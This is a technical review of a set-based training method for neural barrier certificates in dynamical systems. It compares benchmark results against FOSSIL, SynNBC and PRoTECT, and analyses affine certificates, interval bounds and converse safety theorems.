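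They compared their method with three existing tools. The first is FOSSIL, which alternates between training a network and checking it. When its logical solver finds a state that violates a barrier condition, FOSSIL adds this counterexample to the samples and trains again (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, *Fossil 2.0*, 2023). Edwards and colleagues found that a single counterexample is too little to train the network well, so FOSSIL also adds random points around it and follows the gradient to states where the violation is worse.

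SynNBC runs a similar cycle but checks its candidates with sum-of-squares programming, which requires networks that expand into polynomials. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials can never be negative, and searching for such a sum is a convex optimisation problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. In *Polynomial Neural Barrier Certificate Synthesis of Hybrid Systems via Counterexample Guidance*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues apply the same combination to systems that switch between several sets of equations.

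The third tool, *PRoTECT* (Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei, 2024), uses no neural network. It represents the certificate as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and finds the coefficients by sum-of-squares programming. It tries several even degrees in parallel and, for systems without randomness, stops at the first success. It accepts only polynomial dynamics, and the user enters each set as a box with lower and upper bounds.

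Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran their method on a 2020 MacBook Pro with an M1 chip. They could not install FOSSIL on it, so they ran FOSSIL on a laptop with an Intel i7-13700H, a newer and more powerful processor, which should favour FOSSIL. However, their method runs in MATLAB and FOSSIL runs in Python, so differences of a fraction of a second mean little. They list their method's settings for every benchmark but give none for the other tools.

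### Results for up to nine variables

The set-based method succeeded in all 130 runs. FOSSIL succeeded in all ten runs on ten of the 13 benchmarks and in at least seven of ten runs on the other three. The set-based method had the lower mean time on nine benchmarks. FOSSIL was faster on the other four, which all have two or three variables, so the paper's statement that FOSSIL is "consistently slower" is wrong.

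SynNBC and PRoTECT failed on all five benchmarks with nonpolynomial dynamics, which neither tool can process. PRoTECT allows any number of unsafe regions, according to Wooding and colleagues, and in the comparison it solved the benchmark with two unsafe regions in 0.2 seconds. It failed on the one that also has two initial sets. Kranzlmüller and colleagues' claim that neither tool can handle several initial or unsafe sets is therefore only partly true of PRoTECT.

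Two families of benchmarks contain systems with increasing numbers of state variables. The Peruffo systems are linear, and the largest is the eight-dimensional system from the previous section. The Ratschan systems contain sine terms. The table gives mean times in seconds, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

| Benchmark | Variables | Set-based method | FOSSIL | SynNBC | PRoTECT |
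|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo | 4 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.8 |
| Peruffo | 6 | 3.1 | 12.2 (70%) | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Peruffo | 8 | 1.0 | 47.7 (80%) | 25.6 | 67.8 |
| Ratschan | 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | – | – |

The set-based method is much faster on the Peruffo systems. With eight variables, it was 48 times as fast as FOSSIL. PRoTECT's time rose about tenfold with every two additional variables. On the Ratschan systems, all the times are short, and FOSSIL took only about half a second longer than the set-based method. FOSSIL never needed a second round of training there, so the train-and-check cycle that the new method is meant to replace ran only once.

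FOSSIL's lower success rates may be due to a limit on the number of cycles. In their own experiments, Edwards and colleagues count a run as a failure if it has not succeeded after 25 cycles. In the comparison, FOSSIL needed an average of 17.4 cycles for the eight-dimensional system, with a standard deviation of 7.4. If the same limit applied, some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more cycles. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since a tool that succeeds 80% of the time has an 11% chance of ten successes in a row.

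The results for the eight-dimensional system agree fairly well with earlier results for FOSSIL. Edwards and colleagues used the same equations and the same initial and unsafe boxes, and report a mean of 52 seconds and a success rate of 70%. Training took about 33 of the 52 seconds and the solver took 19. In *Fossil 2.0*, a benchmark with the same description took 124 seconds, including 32 for training. The solver's share varies a lot, but even with an instant solver FOSSIL would have needed about half a minute. Part of the set-based method's advantage must therefore come from faster training, not only from skipping the verification step.

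The solver's time grows quickly with the number of variables. In *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, the solver took 0.17 seconds in total for the Peruffo system with four variables, 1.3 seconds for six and 74.6 seconds for eight. Training took between 75 and 96 seconds in each case. The advantage of a method without such a solver could therefore grow with the number of variables.

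It is harder to say how the set-based method itself scales. Its time on the Peruffo systems rose from four to six variables and fell from six to eight because the number of training epochs (passes through the training loop) did the same, averaging 25, 3,187 and 643. For eight variables the standard deviation was 1,239, almost twice the average, so the random starting weights had a greater effect on the time than the number of variables did. The three systems also differ in their dynamics as well as their dimension. The last variable damps its own motion with a coefficient of 3,980 in the four-variable system, 800 in the six-variable system and 20 in the eight-variable system.

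### Affine certificates in all the larger systems

Kranzlmüller and colleagues used a single linear layer for every benchmark with more than three variables, so all six of these certificates are affine, of the form B(x) = w·x + b. In the main experiments, they used networks with hidden neurons only for systems with up to three variables.

This does not make the comparison on the eight-dimensional system unfair, because FOSSIL's network there was probably affine too. Edwards and colleagues used ten hidden neurons with a linear activation, which together compute a single affine function. The 2020 paper that introduced the system had already reported a solution with two such neurons. But using an affine certificate limits what the results can show about neural networks in high dimensions, because it avoids most of the difficulties of set-based training. Zonotopes enclose the certificate's values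 exactly, and its gradient is constant. If the dynamics are also linear, the bound on the Lie derivative is exact for each piece of the enclosure, and the only remaining looseness comes from states in the piece that are not on the zero-level set.

Both families are in fact easy enough that a single piece can be sufficient, as two certificates constructed by hand show.

A Ratschan system consists of a variable x₁ that rises at a rate close to 1 and up to four pairs of variables that swing like pendulums. The state space allows every variable to lie between −0.3 and 0.3. In the first pair, dx₂/dt = x₃. Consider the certificate

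B(x) = −x₁ − 3.2x₂ − 0.945.

- On the initial set, x₁ is at least −0.3 and x₂ at least −0.2, so B is at most 0.3 + 0.64 − 0.945 = −0.005.
- On the unsafe set, x₁ is at most −0.15 and x₂ at most −0.25, so B is at least 0.15 + 0.8 − 0.945 = 0.005.
- The Lie derivative is −dx₁/dt − 3.2x₃. With up to nine variables, x₁ rises at a rate of at least 0.976, and x₃ is at least −0.3, so the Lie derivative is at most −0.976 + 0.96 = −0.016.

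The last bound holds in the whole state space, so the proof needs no enclosure of the zero-level set. Multiplying B by a constant can achieve any required margin. The same B works for three, five, seven and nine variables. The additional pendulums influence x₁ only through terms with a factor of 1/100, so the certificate does not need to depend on them. The Ratschan family therefore tests whether extra variables slow down the calculation, but adding them hardly changes the safety problem.

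For the eight-dimensional Peruffo system, the previous section introduced a weighted sum u of the eight variables with du/dt = −u. The weights add up to 7,200, so u lies between −15,840 and 15,840 in the state space. Let

B = −u − 12,900.

B is at most −19,380 on the initial set and at least 60 on the unsafe set. Its Lie derivative equals u. On the zero-level set, u is −12,900, which is only 2,940 above its lowest possible value, so no variable there can exceed its minimum of −2.2 by more than 2,940 divided by its weight. The shrinking step uses this bound to cut the box to x₂ ≤ −0.59, x₃ ≤ −0.95 and x₄ ≤ −0.39, and leaves the other five variables unchanged. Over the remaining box, u is at most −878, so the Lie derivative is negative there and the total loss is zero without any splits.

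The position of the plane matters, though. The certificate −u − 1000 from the previous section is equally valid, but its zero-level set passes near the middle of the box, so shrinking removes nothing and the upper bound on the Lie derivative is 15,840. Training can avoid this by moving the plane into a corner of the state space, where the box around it is small.

Affine certificates for linear systems also don't require a neural network. Suppose the dynamics are f(x) = Ax. Choose a number μ and demand that

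w·Ax + μ(w·x + b) < 0 for every x in the state space.

Wherever B is zero, the second term vanishes, so the inequality implies the condition on the Lie derivative. For a fixed μ, the inequality and the conditions on the initial and unsafe boxes are all linear in the weights w and the bias b, so a linear program can find a certificate or prove that none exists for that μ. For a box with eight variables, the program has a few dozen unknowns. By the duality theorem of linear programming, every valid affine certificate satisfies the inequality for some μ, so searching over all values of μ cannot miss a valid affine certificate. In the eight-dimensional Peruffo system, μ = 1 works, because the left side then equals −12,900 for the certificate above.

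None of the three compared tools uses this shortcut. PRoTECT comes closest, but it tries only even degrees, so it starts with quadratic polynomials, which have 45 coefficients for eight variables, while linear ones have nine. A linear program would have been a useful fourth comparison on the Peruffo systems and would probably have been hard to beat.

### Hidden layers with four variables

Kranzlmüller and colleagues also trained networks with hidden layers on the four-dimensional Peruffo system. They compared the affine network, one with a single hidden layer of eight neurons, and one with two hidden layers of five neurons each. They trained each with four settings for the enclosure of the zero-level set. Each cell below gives the success rate over ten runs and the mean time.

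| Rounds of splitting | Splits | Dimensions split | Affine | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 100%, 0.6 s | 40%, 47 s | 40%, 99 s |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 100%, 0.6 s | 90%, 48 s | 30%, 146 s |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 100%, 0.9 s | 60%, 232 s | 30%, 309 s |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 100%, 1.3 s | 80%, 362 s | 50%, 440 s |

Hidden layers made training 80 to 340 times as slow, and no combination with a hidden layer succeeded in every run. The number of variables is the same in every column, so dimension alone cannot explain the difference. Neither can a lack of expressive power, because an affine function solves this problem, and a network with a smooth activation can approximate an affine function arbitrarily closely by keeping its neurons in the range where the activation is almost linear. The larger networks can therefore represent good certificates, but training often failed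 to find one whose bounds the method could prove.

Most of the extra time came from a larger number of epochs. The affine network needed 25 to 31 epochs on average, and the others needed between 3,207 and 7,531. This may be partly because the hidden neurons bend the zero-level set and loosen the bounds on the gradient, so the loss stays positive for longer and its jumps can disturb training more often.

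Kranzlmüller and colleagues conclude that how complex the network must be depends more on the system's dynamics than on its number of variables. Their results are consistent with this, since an affine certificate was enough for a benchmark with nine variables but not for one with two variables, an exponential and a sine. But none of the benchmarks combines many variables with the need for a curved certificate, and one would expect that combination to require more computation.

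### The number of pieces

Kranzlmüller and colleagues also argue for scalability with a formula. They show that one training iteration takes time proportional to at most

λ·(m²·q·κ + τ).

Here, λ is the number of pieces that cover the zero-level set, m is the width of the widest layer (counting the input), q is the number of generators, κ is the number of layers and τ is the number of operations needed to evaluate f. In the worst case, the complexity is closer to cubic in the number of variables, since q also includes one generator per variable, although the paper describes it as quadratic. Doubling the number of variables multiplies the bound by about eight at most, as long as λ stays the same and τ does not grow disproportionately.

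However, λ may not stay the same as state variables are added. The formula takes the number of pieces as given, and the proof does not count the regions that the method encloses and then discards while searching for the zero-level set. The bound also applies to only one iteration and doesn't limit how many iterations training needs.

How many pieces there can be depends on the three enclosure settings. The paper names them without giving a formula, but a natural reading is that each round divides a region into s parts along each of d dimensions. One round then turns a region into s^d smaller ones, and ι rounds can produce up to

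s^(d·ι)

pieces before the method discards any. For the Peruffo system with eight variables, Kranzlmüller and colleagues used two rounds with four splits but divided only two dimensions. This gives at most 4⁴ = 256 pieces. With the same settings in all eight dimensions, the limit would be 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion.

They made the same restriction for six Peruffo variables and for seven and nine Ratschan variables. The largest possible number of pieces therefore did not rise with the dimension:

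| Benchmark | Variables | Dimensions split | Largest possible number of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo | 4 | 4 | 4,096 |
| Peruffo | 6 | 2 | 256 |
| Peruffo | 8 | 2 | 256 |
| Ratschan | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Ratschan | 5 | 5 | 1,024 |
| Ratschan | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Ratschan | 9 | 2 | 256 |

The times in the experiment with hidden layers support this reading of the settings. With one hidden layer, the approximate time per epoch (mean time divided by mean number of epochs) was 10 to 12 milliseconds for the two settings that allow 4,096 pieces and 68 to 83 milliseconds for the two that allow 65,536. With two hidden layers, it was 17 to 19 and 81 to 96 milliseconds. The number of rounds alone cannot explain the difference. With one hidden layer, two rounds of eight splits in two dimensions took 10 milliseconds per epoch, while two rounds of four splits in all four dimensions took 68.

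Kranzlmüller and colleagues also tried several settings on a three-dimensional benchmark. Three of these settings look very different, but each allows 4,096 pieces, and an epoch took between 10 and 18 milliseconds. The setting they used for this benchmark in their main experiments allows 32,768 pieces, and an epoch took about 53 milliseconds.

Sixteen times as many possible pieces increased the time per epoch only four- to eightfold, presumably because the method discards many regions early and processes the others together. On a two-dimensional benchmark, 256 and 4,096 possible pieces took about the same time, so other costs seem to dominate when there are few pieces. The link between the number of pieces and the time per epoch is inferred from the published times, since the paper does not report how many pieces there actually were.

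Discarding regions does not stop the exponential growth either. Splitting each dimension into four parts twice gives 16 slices per dimension. A flat zero-level set perpendicular to one axis crosses only one slice along that axis but all 16 along every other. It passes through 16 of 256 cells with two variables, and through 16⁷, or about 268 million, of the 4.3 billion cells with eight. The surface has one dimension fewer than the state space, so with n variables, discarding the cells it does not cross only reduces the count from 16ⁿ to 16ⁿ⁻¹.

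With 65,536 possible pieces, the network with one hidden layer took about one microsecond per possible piece and epoch. Roughly extrapolating at the same rate, one epoch with eight variables and 4.3 billion possible pieces would take more than an hour, and the four-dimensional runs with hidden layers needed thousands of epochs. The actual time would be longer, because each piece also requires more computation with eight variables than with four.

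However, the method needs to split only in directions where the bounds are loose. If a certificate with many inputs bends in just two directions and the dynamics are nearly linear in the others, a few hundred well-placed pieces may be enough. The splitting rule from the group's earlier verifier would suit such a case, because it splits whatever contributes most to the size of the output enclosure. Whether training finds such certificates is an open question, because the largest system on which Kranzlmüller and colleagues report results for a network with hidden neurons has four variables.

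## How does the method handle nonlinear dynamics?

Only the Lie derivative in the set-based loss depends on the velocity f. The losses for the unsafe and initial sets and the cover of the zero-level set depend only on the network B. A nonlinear f therefore changes a single step of the method, the enclosure of the velocities on each piece of the cover. This is the basis for the claim by Kranzlmüller and colleagues that their approach "naturally handles complex nonlinear dynamics".

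### Velocities with exponentials and sines

The benchmark called Exponential has two state variables and the velocities

f₁ = exp(−x₁) + x₂ − 1 and f₂ = −sin²(x₁).

Suppose x₁ lies between 0 and 0.5 on one piece, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.3. Since exp(−x₁) decreases as x₁ grows, its exact bounds are its values at the two ends, 1 and 0.607. Adding x₂ − 1 gives f₁ in [−0.193, 0.3]. The sine rises from 0 to 0.479 on this piece, so f₂ lies in [−0.230, 0].

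*Implementation of Interval Arithmetic in CORA 2016* (Althoff and Grebenyuk) gives rules like these for all standard functions. Most of the functions are monotonic, or monotonic on each side of zero, so the ends of the interval are enough to find the bounds. For the sine, the paper divides one period into three monotonic regions and distinguishes twelve cases, according to where the two ends of the interval fall. The rules don't always give a finite bound. Dividing by an interval with zero in its interior gives the whole real line, and so does taking the tangent of an interval that contains a pole of the tangent. The loss is then infinite until the pieces avoid such points.

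Sum-of-squares tools need polynomials, so they cannot accept the Exponential system as it stands. But it can be rewritten. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2014), in *Abstraction of Elementary Hybrid Systems by Variable Transformation*, replace every non-polynomial term with a new variable. Here one can set u = exp(−x₁), v = sin(x₁) and w = cos(x₁). The chain rule then gives

- dx₁/dt = u + x₂ − 1
- dx₂/dt = −v²
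- du/dt = −u(u + x₂ − 1)
- dv/dt = w(u + x₂ − 1)
- dw/dt = −v(u + x₂ − 1),

which are all polynomials. The price is three more variables. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables and 126 in five. Interval bounds need no such detour. They don't even require f to be differentiable, so f may contain an absolute value or a motor that cannot exceed its maximum torque.

### A variable that appears twice

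Interval bounds are exact for a formula in which each variable appears only once, as in both Exponential velocities. They become loose when a variable appears more than once. The benchmark called Polynomial has the velocities

f₁ = x₂ and f₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂.

The terms that contain x₁ are −x₁ and x₁³/3. When x₁ is between 0 and 2, the first lies in [−2, 0] and the second in [0, 2.67], so interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2.67] for their sum. The true range is [−0.67, 0.67], with the minimum at x₁ = 1 and the maximum at x₁ = 2. The upper bound of 2.67 would require x₁ to be 0 in the first term and 2 in the second.

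If the same expression is written as x₁·(x₁²/3 − 1), the bracket lies in [−1, 0.33] and the product in [−2, 0.67]. This makes the upper bound exact but leaves the lower bound as loose as before. Repeating a variable doesn't loosen the bounds if the terms containing it all increase or all decrease with that variable. In the Ratschan systems, the velocity −10·sin(x₂) − x₂ contains x₂ twice, but both terms decrease as x₂ increases throughout the state space, so the interval bounds are exact.

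Kranzlmüller and colleagues use interval arithmetic for all nonlinear systems and tighten the resulting bounds by splitting the pieces of the zero-level set. In the example, cutting [0, 2] in half gives bounds of [−1, 0.33] on the left half and [−1.67, 1.67] on the right. With pieces of width h, the upper bound is 0.67 + h, so halving the width halves the excess above 0.67.

The repetition can also occur across coordinates. Suppose the gradient of B is (1, 1) on some piece. The Lie derivative is then f₁ + f₂, and x₂ cancels. But if the program bounds f₁ and f₂ separately, it misses the cancellation. On a piece where x₂ ranges from 0 to 1, it uses x₂ = 1 in the upper bound of f₁ and x₂ = 0 in that of f₂, so the sum of the bounds is 1 too high. This affects the Exponential system too, since x₁ appears in both of its velocities.

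### Linearisation and Taylor models

Linearisation replaces f on each piece with its tangent at the centre and adds an interval that contains the error. In the example, x₁ = 1 + β with β between −1 and 1. At the centre, f is −0.67 and its slope is 0. The second derivative, 2x₁, lies between 0 and 4, so the error lies between 0 and 2β², and hence in [0, 2]. Adding this interval to −0.67 gives [−0.67, 1.33].

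A Taylor model uses a polynomial of higher order plus an error interval. Inserting x₁ = 1 + β into the cubic gives exactly

−0.67 + β² + β³/3,

so a third-order model has no error term. It still has to be turned into bounds, and the simplest way is to apply interval arithmetic to this new polynomial. As β² lies in [0, 1] and β³/3 in [−0.33, 0.33], the result is [−1, 0.67]. The table shows what splitting does to all three methods.

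| Equal pieces of [0, 2] | Interval arithmetic | Linearisation | Third-order Taylor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−2, 2.67] | [−0.67, 1.33] | [−1, 0.67] |
| 2 | [−1.67, 1.67] | [−1, 0.75] | [−1.04, 0.67] |
| 4 | [−1.17, 1.17] | [−0.74, 0.68] | [−0.74, 0.67] |
| 8 | [−0.92, 0.92] | [−0.68, 0.67] | [−0.68, 0.67] |

With eight pieces, linearisation is almost exact, while interval arithmetic is still too high by 0.25. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) gives the general rule that the error of a Taylor model of order n scales with the (n+1)-st power of the domain size. Halving a piece therefore divides the error term by about 4 for linearisation and by about 16 for a third-order model. The table does not show this advantage of the third-order model because all of that model's overestimate comes from bounding the polynomial crudely.

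Higher-order methods can give looser bounds than simpler ones. *Implementation of Taylor Models in CORA 2018* (Althoff, Grebenyuk and Kochdumper, 2018) bounds the sine on the interval from 0 to π/2. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range [0, 1], while a third-order Taylor model gives [−0.12, 1.34]. The paper recommends running several methods and intersecting the results. In its tests, interval arithmetic combined with third-order Taylor models was on average faster and more accurate than sixth-order Taylor models alone. Intersection also works for the cubic above, where, without any splitting, linearisation gives the exact lower bound and the Taylor model gives the exact upper bound, so intersecting them gives the true range.

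Kranzlmüller and colleagues say they chose interval arithmetic with splitting mainly for computational efficiency. This is plausible, because training must bound f on up to thousands of pieces in every epoch. But linearisation would also keep the factors that f₁ and f₂ share, so x₂ would cancel in f₁ + f₂. They mention tighter enclosures as an option but report no experiment with them, so we don't know whether fewer pieces with tighter bounds would train faster.

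### Times on four nonlinear benchmarks

Kranzlmüller and colleagues trained networks with hidden neurons on four nonlinear benchmarks. Exponential and Polynomial have been introduced. Darboux has two variables and the velocities

f₁ = x₂ + 2x₁x₂ and f₂ = −x₁ + 2x₁² − x₂².

Lyapunov has three variables and the velocities

f₁ = −x₂, f₂ = −x₃ and f₃ = −x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃ + x₁³.

The table gives mean times in seconds for the set-based method and the three tools from the previous section, with a dash where a tool found no certificate.

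| Benchmark | Hidden neurons | Set-based method | FOSSIL | SynNBC | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 8 | 5.2 | 5.7 (90% success) | – | – |
| Polynomial | 8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Lyapunov | 8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 16.9 |
| Exponential | 5 + 5 | 19.0 | 0.1 | – | – |

FOSSIL was faster on three of the four. On Darboux, the exception, the half-second difference is much smaller than the spread between runs, with standard deviations of 3.4 and 5.2 seconds.

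On Exponential, the set-based method took more than a hundred times as long as FOSSIL. It needed 1,799 epochs on average, with a learning rate a hundred times smaller than on most other benchmarks. FOSSIL needed 1.1 training-and-checking cycles, so its first candidate was nearly always correct. Separate checks are also fast in two dimensions. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* reports average solver times of 0.002 seconds per check for a version of Exponential with different initial and unsafe sets, and 0.024 seconds for Darboux. Removing the verification step therefore cannot save much time.

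Darboux is a better argument for the set-based method, though because of the shape of the sets rather than the dynamics. Its unsafe region is bounded by a parabola, x₁ + x₂² ≤ 0, which SynNBC and PRoTECT can describe only with boxes. Any box around the unsafe part of the state space must cover x₁ from −2 to 0 and x₂ from −1.41 to 1.41, so it contains the point (0, 1), which is also an initial state. The function would have to be both positive and non-positive at that point, so the problem has no solution. The zonotope that Kranzlmüller and colleagues use instead meets the line x₁ = 0 only between x₂ = −0.25 and 0.25, well away from the initial set. Several smaller boxes would also have avoided the overlap, at least for PRoTECT, which accepts more than one unsafe region.

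### Network size and splitting

Kranzlmüller and colleagues repeated the comparison from the four-dimensional Peruffo system on Lyapunov and Exponential, using the same three networks and four splitting settings. Each cell gives the success rate over ten runs and the mean time.

| Rounds × splits | Lyapunov, affine | Lyapunov, one hidden layer | Lyapunov, two hidden layers | Exponential, one hidden layer | Exponential, two hidden layers |
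|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 8 | 20%, 5.9 s | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 × 4 | 60%, 4.5 s | 80%, 4.9 s | 70%, 14.5 s | 0% | 0% |
| 2 × 8 | 50%, 5.1 s | 100%, 1.2 s | 80%, 19.1 s | 60%, 8.8 s | 90%, 11.7 s |
| 4 × 2 | 50%, 7.2 s | 100%, 5.6 s | 40%, 32.2 s | 60%, 12.0 s | 40%, 14.3 s |

The affine network never solved Exponential within the limit of 10,000 epochs, so the table omits it.

A single round of splitting was too coarse for every network with hidden neurons. Finer splitting often helped, but the number of possible pieces does not explain all the differences. On Exponential, two rounds of four splits and four rounds of two splits both allow at most 256 pieces, yet for networks with hidden layers, two rounds failed in all 20 runs and four rounds succeeded in ten of 20. More rounds also mean more shrinking between splits, so the same number of pieces probably covers a smaller area.

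On Lyapunov, the last three settings all allow 4,096 pieces, yet the largest network's success rate ranged from 40% to 80%. With only ten runs per setting, some of this variation may be chance. On both benchmarks, the largest network was slower than the one with a single hidden layer in every setting where both succeeded. The best result for Exponential, 90%, came from the largest network. In the main experiments, the same network with two rounds of ten splits succeeded in all ten runs.

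### Affine certificates for nonlinear systems

Kranzlmüller and colleagues conclude from the failures on Exponential that an affine network is not expressive enough for complex systems, and that polynomial and nonpolynomial dynamics require deeper networks. The first conclusion is wrong for this benchmark, and the second is wrong for three of the four. The following affine functions satisfy all the barrier conditions for the sets that the paper prints:

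| Benchmark | B(x) | Largest value on the initial set | Smallest value on the unsafe set | Largest Lie derivative where B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 0.45 − 0.75x₁ − x₂ | −0.55 | 0.075 | −0.099 |
| Lyapunov | x₁ − 0.5x₂ − x₃ − 2.4 | −0.775 | 0.1 | −1.8 |
| Exponential | x₂ − 0.1x₁ − 0.25 | −0.26 | 0.05 | −0.023 |

One can check the last column for Darboux by hand. B is zero where x₂ = 0.45 − 0.75x₁. Substituting this into the Lie derivative gives −0.135 + 0.2125x₁ − 0.3125x₁², which has a maximum of about −0.099. The unsafe value in the table holds for the whole zonotope, not just the region inside the parabola.

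Given this result, the earlier failures on the Darboux benchmark are surprising. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* cites earlier work in which a convex method failed with polynomials of degree six, and reports its own failed attempt with SOSTOOLS, using polynomials up to degree four. These methods may have failed because convex methods usually replace the condition on the zero-level set with a stronger one that is easier to optimise. The strictest version imposes the Lie derivative condition on the whole state space, and the affine certificate above would fail it because its Lie derivative at (0, −2) is +5.5.

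For Exponential, the enclosure could also have proved the affine certificate. Cutting the range of x₁ into 16 equal slices and shrinking each slice to the line gives a negative interval bound for the Lie derivative on all of them. Three of the four splitting settings allow at least that many slices. Multiplying B by a large enough constant then gives any required margin. The affine network's failure must therefore come from training rather than from a lack of expressive power.

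The geometry suggests why training is difficult. At x₁ = 0, the sine is zero, so the state moves only horizontally, with velocity x₂. A horizontal line B = x₂ − b therefore has a Lie derivative of exactly zero there. Tilting the line to B = x₂ − w·x₁ − b, with w and b positive, gives a Lie derivative of −w·b where it crosses x₁ = 0. But the corner (1, 0.4) of the unsafe set must stay above the line, so w + b must be less than 0.4, which keeps w·b below 0.04. Only a narrow range of w and b can give a valid certificate of this form, and loose bounds narrow it further.

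The Polynomial system needs a curved certificate. A check of all the lines that separate its initial set from its unsafe set found none that works. Lines that satisfy the Lie-derivative condition near the centre tend to fail it further left. For example, B = −0.2x₁ − x₂ − 0.68 separates the two sets, but its Lie derivative is +0.44 at (−2, −0.28), a point on its zero-level set.

The positions of the initial and unsafe sets can make a curved certificate necessary even when the dynamics are linear. In the Two Barriers benchmark, every state moves straight towards the origin. The two initial squares are centred at (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the two unsafe squares at (0.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 0.5). Both pairs of centres have the same midpoint, (2, 2). An affine function that is non-positive at the centres of the initial squares is also non-positive at (2, 2), and one that is positive at the centres of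 the unsafe squares is positive there, so no affine function can separate the sets. With ten hidden neurons, the set-based method solved this problem in 0.6 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for FOSSIL.

### Evidence from the nonpolynomial systems

The Polynomial and Two Barriers benchmarks are the clearest evidence that set-based training can find a curved certificate where a flat one is impossible. Both have two variables, and set-based training was faster than FOSSIL on one and slower on the other. The published results therefore support the claim that the method applies to many kinds of dynamics, but not that it is generally faster on nonlinear ones.

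Kranzlmüller and colleagues also conclude that their method outperforms earlier ones particularly on high-dimensional and nonpolynomial systems. For nonpolynomial systems, this conclusion rests on the Ratschan family, where affine certificates were enough. Such a certificate can avoid the sines altogether. The hand-built one from the previous section uses only x₁ and x₂, whose velocities are linear, so the Lie derivative multiplies every velocity that contains a sine by zero. Verifying a nine-variable nonpolynomial benchmark can therefore require no bound on a nonlinear function.

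## What does it mean when the loss stays above zero?

A loss that stays above zero does not refute the property, because loose bounds can keep it positive even when the network is already a valid certificate. The training algorithm of Kranzlmüller and colleagues repeats as long as the loss is positive and has no other stopping rule, so someone has to decide when to interrupt it and what to conclude. Four causes can produce a positive loss:

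| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate exists | Search for a trajectory from the initial set to the unsafe set | The search finds one |
| The network cannot represent any certificate | Train a larger network | The larger network reaches zero |
| The bounds are too loose to prove a valid certificate | Keep the weights and split more finely | The loss falls to zero |
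| Training does not find a certificate that the bounds could prove | Train again from other random weights | Another run reaches zero |

Finer splitting is the easiest test to run because it needs no training. A search that finds no unsafe trajectory proves little, because it may have missed one. Ten failures in ten runs also prove little, because a setting with a 26% success rate would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Success with a larger network is ambiguous, because the larger network also changes the bounds and the course of training. Kranzlmüller and colleagues attributed the affine network's failure on Exponential to a lack of expressive power, although an affine certificate exists.

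### Safe systems without a certificate

If the system is unsafe, no certificate exists. A single trajectory from the initial set to the unsafe set proves that the system is unsafe, and random simulations may find one. A more targeted search uses gradient descent to adjust the starting state so that the trajectory gets closer to the unsafe set, much as an adversarial attack looks for a misclassified image. One can also search for states where the current network violates a barrier condition, but such a state shows only that this network is not a valid certificate, not that the system is unsafe.

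Safe systems can lack a certificate too. The earlier rotation f(x) = (−x₂, x₁) is an example if the initial states are at most 1 from the origin and the unsafe states are at least 2 from it. Every state circles the origin at a constant distance, so the system is safe. If B satisfied all three barrier conditions, it would be zero somewhere between the two sets, and it would fall from positive to negative as a trajectory passed that point. After a full turn, the state returns to where it started and B returns to its old value, so B must have risen through zero on the way. The Lie derivative cannot be negative there, which contradicts the third condition.

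Adding a little damping changes this. With f(x) = (−x₂ − 0.01x₁, x₁ − 0.01x₂), the distance from the origin shrinks by about 1% per time unit. The function B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 2 is then a certificate, with a Lie derivative of −0.04 on its zero-level set.

In the frictionless system, a constant outward push, however weak, would eventually carry a state from the inner disc into the unsafe region. Ratschan calls a system robustly safe if it stays safe even when its velocity deviates from f by up to some fixed positive amount. He proves that every robustly safe system has a barrier certificate if f is smooth, the closures of the initial and unsafe sets do not meet, and the set of safe states is bounded.

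His proof builds the certificate from travel times. It starts with the set of all states that disturbed trajectories can reach from the initial set. B(x) is the time that the undisturbed trajectory through x still needs to reach the border of this set, and it becomes negative once the trajectory has crossed. B therefore falls by one per time unit, so its Lie derivative is −1. Robust safety ensures that each trajectory crosses the border only once and that B is continuous near it. He then smooths B to give it a gradient. The resulting certificate satisfies the Lie-derivative condition with a margin throughout a band around the zero-level set. Set-based training needs this band because the pieces of its enclosure always extend a little beyond the zero-level set.

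Conversely, the loss can reach zero only if the system tolerates some disturbance, at least while its trajectories remain in the state space, because the margin ε allows for small errors in the velocity. The certificate for the system with friction holds for disturbances up to about 0.014. As friction decreases, this limit shrinks and training needs tighter bounds.

Earlier converse theorems covered fewer systems. Prajna and Rantzer's 2005 theorem requires, in essence, that some function strictly decrease along all trajectories, which Ratschan calls a Slater-like condition. No such function exists if the state space contains a state at rest, as it does in the Polynomial benchmark. Wisniewski and Sloth used robustness instead, but only for Morse-Smale systems, a class with simple long-term behaviour. Ratschan's theorem does not cover every system either, since it requires a smooth f. *On the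 Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) shows that a safe system may have no barrier function of the usual kind if it allows several trajectories from the same state.

Ratschan's conditions require a bounded safe set, so everything far away counts as unsafe. In the benchmarks, the unsafe sets are small regions inside a box. Treating everything outside the box as unsafe would meet the requirement, but several benchmarks would then be unsafe because their trajectories leave the box. Those benchmarks have certificates anyway, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

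### Networks with nearly exact bounds

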